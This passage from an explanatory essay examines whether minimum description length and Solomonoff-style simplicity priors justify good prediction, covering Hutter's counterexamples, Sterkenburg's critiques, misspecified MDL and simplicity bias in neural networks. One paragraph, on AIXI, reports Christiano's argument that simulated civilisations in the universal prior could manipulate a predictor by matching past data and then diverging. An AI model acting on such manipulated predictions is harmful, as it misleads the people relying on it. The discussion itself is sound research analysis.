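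*Sequential Predictions Based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2005) states that the theorem is correct but the corollary is wrong. The preprint's proof of the theorem relies on the false convergence result, but the theorem still holds because, on a random sequence, Km(x), -log M(x) and -log μ(x) all stay within a constant of one another, and so do their increases from x to xy.

The corollary fails because a constant that hardly matters for the length of a whole sequence can exceed the difference in code length between two possible next bits. If the next bit is 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, the two code lengths differ by log 1.5, or 0.58 bits, but the theorem allows an error of many bits. The theorem also covers only the continuation that occurs, while a forecaster has to compare it with others that don't. Vitányi and Li recommend a long continuation y to make the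 constant less important, but two long continuations can also be almost equally probable.

Km also takes only whole-number values. A forecaster who turns differences in Km into odds can get 1 to 1, 2 to 1 or 4 to 1, but nothing in between, so the probability of a 1 can come out as 1/3 or 1/2 but never as 0.4. Hutter shows that this can be costly on any universal machine. Suppose that a forecaster must choose among three actions at each step:

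| Action | Cost if the bit is 0 | Cost if the bit is 1 | Expected cost if a 1 has probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Bet on 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Abstain | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0.375 |

Abstaining is best, but a forecaster who puts the probability of a 1 at 1/3 or less will prefer to bet on 0, and one who puts it at 1/2 or more will prefer to bet on 1. A forecaster who relies on Km therefore never abstains, and loses about 7% more than necessary at every step.

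Hutter also has a counterexample for the corollary's simpler task, picking the most probable continuation. In a version with ten-bit code words, the source produces blocks of 11 bits, chosen at random from a list of 1,024. One block starts with 0 and the other 1,023 start with 1. The machine reads one code word for each block but outputs the blocks only after it reads the code word for the block that starts with 0. After any number of complete blocks, a program that continues with 0 needs only this code word. A program that continues with 1 needs a code word for one of the other blocks followed by this one, which makes it ten bits longer. Km therefore favours 0, although the next bit is 1 with probability 1,023/1,024.

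This happens at the start of every block, so more data do not help. To make the machine universal, Hutter lets it run any other program with 31 extra bits. With high probability, the extra bits make those programs too long to change the comparison. The machine is contrived, and Hutter does not suggest that Km fails on sequences that occur in practice.

Km does better when the source is deterministic and computable, and so can produce only one sequence. Km(x) never falls as x grows, and it can't exceed the length of the shortest program for the whole sequence. If that program has 500 bits, the correct next bit adds to Km at no more than 500 steps. But a wrong bit may also add nothing. Hutter proves that wrong bits eventually do add to Km, but the general bound on how long this takes is exponential in Km, about 2^500 in this example.

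Such delays can occur. Hutter describes a universal machine with one 64-bit program that prints zeros forever, while nearly all the other 64-bit programs print some number of zeros and then switch to ones, each at a different point. If the data are all zeros, Km is the same for another zero as for a switch to one, and this tie lasts for 2^64 - 2 steps. M avoids the tie because, at almost every step, the programs that continue with a zero vastly outnumber the one that switches. The probabilities M gives to a switch add up to only about 44 over the whole period.

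Prefix complexity K, the measure used in ideal MDL, is even worse for prediction. A program for a string of zeros has to specify where the string ends, so K can fall when an extra zero makes the length a power of two. Hutter concludes that K "completely fails" as a basis for prediction.

### Predicting with one probabilistic hypothesis

The differences no longer have to be whole numbers if the forecaster selects a probability distribution instead of a program for one sequence. Two-part MDL selects the distribution ν with the smallest K(ν) - log ν(x) and uses it to predict the next bit. The minimized quantity is the Bayesian sum with a universal prior, so the method predicts with the most probable hypothesis, as in the coin example.

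Jan Poland and Marcus Hutter studied two-part MDL in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* (2004) and later papers. They proved that if the true source μ is in a countable class of candidates, the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one. The total expected squared error is finite, but their bound on it is proportional to 2^K(μ), while the mixture's is proportional to K(μ). When K(μ) is 20 bits, the mixture's bound is about 7, and the bound for two-part MDL is about a million times a constant. In *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* (2006), they showed that errors of this exponential size can occur even when all the candidates are biased coins, though for some important classes of coins two-part MDL has a bound comparable to the mixture's.

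## Does the result support arguments that learning systems favour simple hypotheses?

A common argument for expecting simplicity from a learning system has three steps:

1. The system behaves like a Bayesian whose prior favours simple hypotheses.
2. It therefore settles on the shortest account of its data.
3. That account therefore holds for new data too, or reveals what the system has learned.

Vitányi and Li's theorem is relevant only to the step from the universal prior m to choosing the hypothesis that gives the shortest account of the data. A Bayesian who uses m and picks the most probable hypothesis already minimises K(H) - log Pr(D|H). The theorem adds only that K(D|H) can replace -log Pr(D|H) for admissible hypotheses. A learner that averages over hypotheses, as in Solomonoff induction, does not choose a single account.

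The theorem gives no reason to think that any real system has such a prior. Vitányi and Li introduce m as a "new assumption" that one is free to make. The theorem also does not connect the chosen hypothesis with the truth, and they write that for ideal MDL "there are only data and no true hypothesis". The theorem compares two choices made with the same prior, so if the prior suits the problem badly, the two rules can agree on a bad hypothesis.

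### Does the universal prior justify Occam's razor?

Arguments that short accounts of data predict well usually rest on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. Vitányi and Li begin their preprint with the common belief that theories which compress data better also predict better. They remark that apparently nobody has proved this in general, and set out to show that compression is "almost always the best strategy". Li and Vitányi's textbook has nearly the same passage. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, quotes the textbook rather than the 2000 article and reconstructs the argument behind the passage. The argument is that the universal semimeasure M favours sequences with short programs, and its predictions converge to the true probabilities, so a preference for simplicity seems to lead to the truth.

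Sterkenburg objects that this argument is circular. Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter proved in 2013 that one can define the same class of predictors without mentioning program length. The class consists of the Bayesian mixtures of all the semimeasures that a program can approximate from below, with weights that a program can also approximate. Anyone who predicts with M therefore assumes that the source is one of these semimeasures, and the proof that M's predictions converge relies on the same assumption.

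Convergence isn't specific to simplicity either. If a Bayesian gives the true source a prior weight of w, their expected total code length is at most -log w bits more than that of someone who knows the source. If the weight is 2^-20, the limit is 20 bits, whether the source got that weight for being simple or for some other reason. Sterkenburg makes this objection only about prediction, not about structure functions or practical MDL. But ideal MDL also takes its preference for simple hypotheses from a universal prior, so the theorem can't justify that preference either.

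One reply is to derive the prior from a weaker assumption. In *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, Lang assumes that the history of the world is the output of a program chosen by fair coin flips. The chance that the program begins with a particular description of L bits is 2^-L, so hypotheses with shorter descriptions get more weight. The predictions still converge if an adversary chose the program instead.

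Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that fair coin flips are not essential, because almost any other computable random source leads to the same class of predictors. With most of these sources, a program's probability no longer depends only on its length. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, a program made of ten heads has probability 0.35, while one made of ten tails has probability one in ten billion. Lang also regards the randomly chosen program as only a useful model.

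A better reply, which Sterkenburg suggested in 2016, treats computability as a limit on forecasters instead of on the world. If every prediction method that people can design is computable, one can mix all these methods. On any sequence, whatever its source, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of a given method by at most -log of the method's weight. A forecaster with such a mixture could do about as well as anyone can, which would support the view of Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, that Solomonoff arguably solved the problem of formalising optimal induction.

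In the 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg rejects this reply too, using an argument Hilary Putnam made in 1963. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor then loses at least one bit at every step. But the sequence is computable, so some other computable predictor gets every bit right and loses nothing. No computable method can therefore match all the others. The argument doesn't apply to M only because M isn't computable, and no program can even approximate its next-bit predictions steadily from below. Anyone making a forecast must stop at some approximation of M, which lacks the guarantee.

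Favouring simple hypotheses may have a different justification. Sterkenburg's *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* defends regularisation, which gives up some fit to the data for a simpler hypothesis, as a means to certain guarantees. One is that performance on the training data is a fair guide to performance on new data. This defence comes from statistical learning theory and does not need a universal prior.

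### How much is a 20-bit advantage worth?

If the shortest program for hypothesis A is 100 bits long and the shortest for hypothesis B is 120, then A is about a million (2^20) times as probable as B under the universal prior m, before any data come in.

These lengths depend on the universal machine. If the original machine is U, we can build another, V, that prints B and stops when a program starts with 0, and runs the rest of the program on U when it starts with 1. V is universal because it can run any program for U with one extra bit. On V, A takes 101 bits and B takes one, so the odds change from a million to one in favour of A to 2^100 to one in favour of B.

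The invariance theorem allows this, because its constant need not be small. Sterkenburg explains that if one fixes two machines first, their complexities per bit converge as the sequence grows, but if one fixes the sequence first, one can choose two machines that make the difference as large as one likes. V is contrived, but two sensible programming languages can easily differ by more than 20 bits. Sterkenburg sees no principled way to single out the most natural machine. Solomonoff long considered this dependence a serious flaw, but later accepted the choice of machine as a subjective part of the prior.

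Data can overcome a bad choice of universal machine. Wyeth argues in *responses to all criticisms of aixi* that the machine merely encodes some prior knowledge, and that Solomonoff induction still converges in any computable environment.

The reply works only when the data favour one hypothesis over the other. If two hypotheses agree on all the training data and differ only on cases outside it, more data of the same kind leave their odds unchanged, and which one is preferred depends on the choice of machine. Convergence is also a property of the ideal predictor, and Sterkenburg notes that two computable approximations need not converge on the same predictions. A defender of Solomonoff induction therefore can't use approximation to answer the charge that it is uncomputable and also use convergence to answer the charge that it depends on the machine.

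AI alignment researchers have argued over the universal machine and prior used in AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which combines Solomonoff induction with planning for reward. Jan Leike showed that for some universal machines, AIXI follows a fixed policy, such as taking the same action forever. Its prior makes every alternative look too risky to try, so it never gets the data that would correct the prior. Wyeth considers this behaviour natural for an agent with such a prior, and notes that people could supply the missing data.

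Paul Christiano has raised a more basic doubt about whether simple hypotheses can be trusted. The universal prior gives less weight to long programs but not to slow ones, so some fairly short programs may simulate whole universes. Their inhabitants might try to manipulate anyone who predicts with M, by making a simulation match past observations and then diverge from later ones. Wyeth at first answered that such hypotheses need extra bits and lose weight with each observation that shows no manipulation. A commenter replied that few extra bits might be needed, since the same laws of physics might produce both the real world and the simulators, and that a civilisation could run an enormous number of simulations. Wyeth now calls Christiano's argument plausible, but an unnecessarily complicated example of what a bad prior can do. The dispute is about the choice of prior, which Vitányi and Li's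 theorem takes as given.

### Can a shorter code be a worse model?

A real learner can't compute the shortest code, so it can only find a series of shorter and shorter ones. Vereshchagin and Vitányi had shown that the shortest two-part code gives the best fit among models of limited complexity. In *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code*, Adriaans and Vitányi found that each shorter code in such a series may not give a better model than the one before it.

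They compare the search to a jigsaw puzzle without recognisable edge pieces. Sorting the pieces by colour helps, because pieces of similar colour are likely to fit together. Sorting them by shape at the start also creates order, but the effort is wasted because the player has to undo it later.

In Vitányi and Li's formal setting, the data are d strings and a model is a set of m strings that contains them. The first part of the code is a program for the set. The second part identifies which d members are the data, and its length in bits is about the logarithm of the number of ways to choose d strings from m. A lower randomness deficiency means a better fit.

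However, the learner may have a needlessly long program for a good model. Suppose the shortest program for the data is 960 bits long, but 900 bits if the machine is given model A and 910 if it is given model B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest program for the model | 60 | 50 |
| Program the learner has found | 100 | 50 |
| Second part of the code | 900 | 940 |
| Length of the learner's code | 1,000 | 990 |
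| Randomness deficiency | 0 | 30 |

A learner who moves from A to B saves 10 bits, but the fit gets worse by 30. With the shortest program for each model, A's code would be 960 bits long, shorter than B's. According to Adriaans and Vitányi, steady improvement requires the program for the model to always be the shortest one, which no computable method can ensure. A large enough drop in code length guarantees a better fit. But they also show that smaller drops can mislead, using a concrete, computable code for a problem where the learner infers a finite automaton (a simple machine that accepts or rejects strings) from accepted strings only.

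The learner cannot simply wait for the shortest code, because each step may take arbitrarily long and a search of only some of the codes can get stuck. Adriaans and Vitányi describe their general results as truths of "a platonic world", which can guide work on the model classes that statisticians use.

### What if no hypothesis in the class is true?

A learner can also go wrong when it finds the shortest code, as in the misspecified problem that Grünwald and Langford constructed. Every example has a label, 0 or 1, and an infinite list of binary features. Each classifier uses the value of a single feature as its prediction of the label.

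Their construction allows a range of error rates. For example, one good classifier could be wrong on a random 20% of examples, and all the others on 30%. These bad classifiers all get the easy 40% of examples right, and on the hard 60% each is right half the time, independently of the others.

A sample of 1,000 examples contains about 600 hard ones. The chance that a particular bad classifier is right on all of them is about 2^-600. But the list of bad classifiers is infinite, and among the first few times 2^600 of them, at least one will almost certainly make no errors on the sample by chance. With the priors that Grünwald and Langford consider, specifying that classifier takes little more than 600 bits, and there are no errors to list. The good classifier takes few bits to specify, but listing its roughly 200 errors takes about 717 bits. MDL therefore selects the bad classifier, which will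 be wrong on 30% of new examples.

More data do not help, because both code lengths grow in proportion to the sample and there is always another classifier that does well on it by chance. The gap between the selected classifier's error rate and the best classifier's can come arbitrarily close to 16.1 percentage points when the best rate is 20%. Choosing the most probable classifier and averaging over all classifiers fail in the same way.

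The cause is the false assumption that a classifier is equally likely to err on every example. The usual method makes this assumption when it turns each classifier into a probability distribution, which is necessary for applying Bayes's rule. None of the resulting distributions is true here, because on easy examples the bad classifiers' features together reveal the label. Requiring the data to be typical doesn't exclude the lucky classifier either, because that classifier, combined with an error rate of zero, gives the observed labels probability 1.

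Simplicity can still be useful in such problems. Grünwald and Langford show that another method always approaches the lowest achievable error rate. This method minimises an upper bound on the error rate, and the bound also depends on the prior.

The same failure occurs outside artificial examples. Grünwald and Roos report that Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen found it in linear regression in 2017. With finitely many models, MDL eventually selects the best one, but it may select arbitrarily bad ones even when the sample is fairly large. Their remedy is to raise the probability of the data to a power η, which an algorithm called Safe Bayesian learns from the data. A value below 1 gives the data less weight relative to the prior. In the example above, with η = 1/2, the good classifier's errors would add about 360 bits to its total instead of 717, and the method would select it.

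### Do neural networks have a simplicity prior?

Some evidence suggests that neural networks start with a bias towards simple functions. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 study by Chris Mingard and colleagues, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They studied fully connected networks that learn Boolean functions, which map a list of yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no output. A function of seven inputs, for example, is a table of 128 outputs, so there are 2^128 possible functions.

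Mingard and colleagues drew a network's parameters at random and looked at how often the network produced each function. These frequencies serve as the network's prior. They roughly followed 2^-K̃(f), where K̃(f) is an estimate of f's complexity based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which exploits repetition. The pattern changed little with the parameters' distribution, and other measures of complexity gave similar results.

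On this scale, a function that is 20 bits simpler than another is about a million times as likely to come up. But there can be up to a million times as many functions at the higher complexity, in which case the two groups are about equally likely overall. So it doesn't follow that a random network usually computes a simple function.

The study supports the claim that some networks have a simplicity prior, but this prior describes networks with random parameters, before training. Lang points out that the analogy with Solomonoff induction might become close if gradient descent, the usual training method, resembled Bayesian updating. Whether the bias leads to good predictions depends on the data. Mingard and colleagues say that it would help to explain generalisation if it matches the simplicity of structured data.

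They describe K̃ as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity and see a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg doubts that the comparison explains anything. K̃ relies on Lempel–Ziv compression, which is one computable method among many and misses patterns that a short program could generate, such as the digits of π. Every predictor also favours short descriptions under some code. Any computable prediction method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction for a suitable universal machine and limit on computation, because one can design the machine to run only that method within the limit. Sterkenburg considers finding a bias like the one in Mingard's networks only a starting point, because researchers still have to work out which kinds of data it suits.
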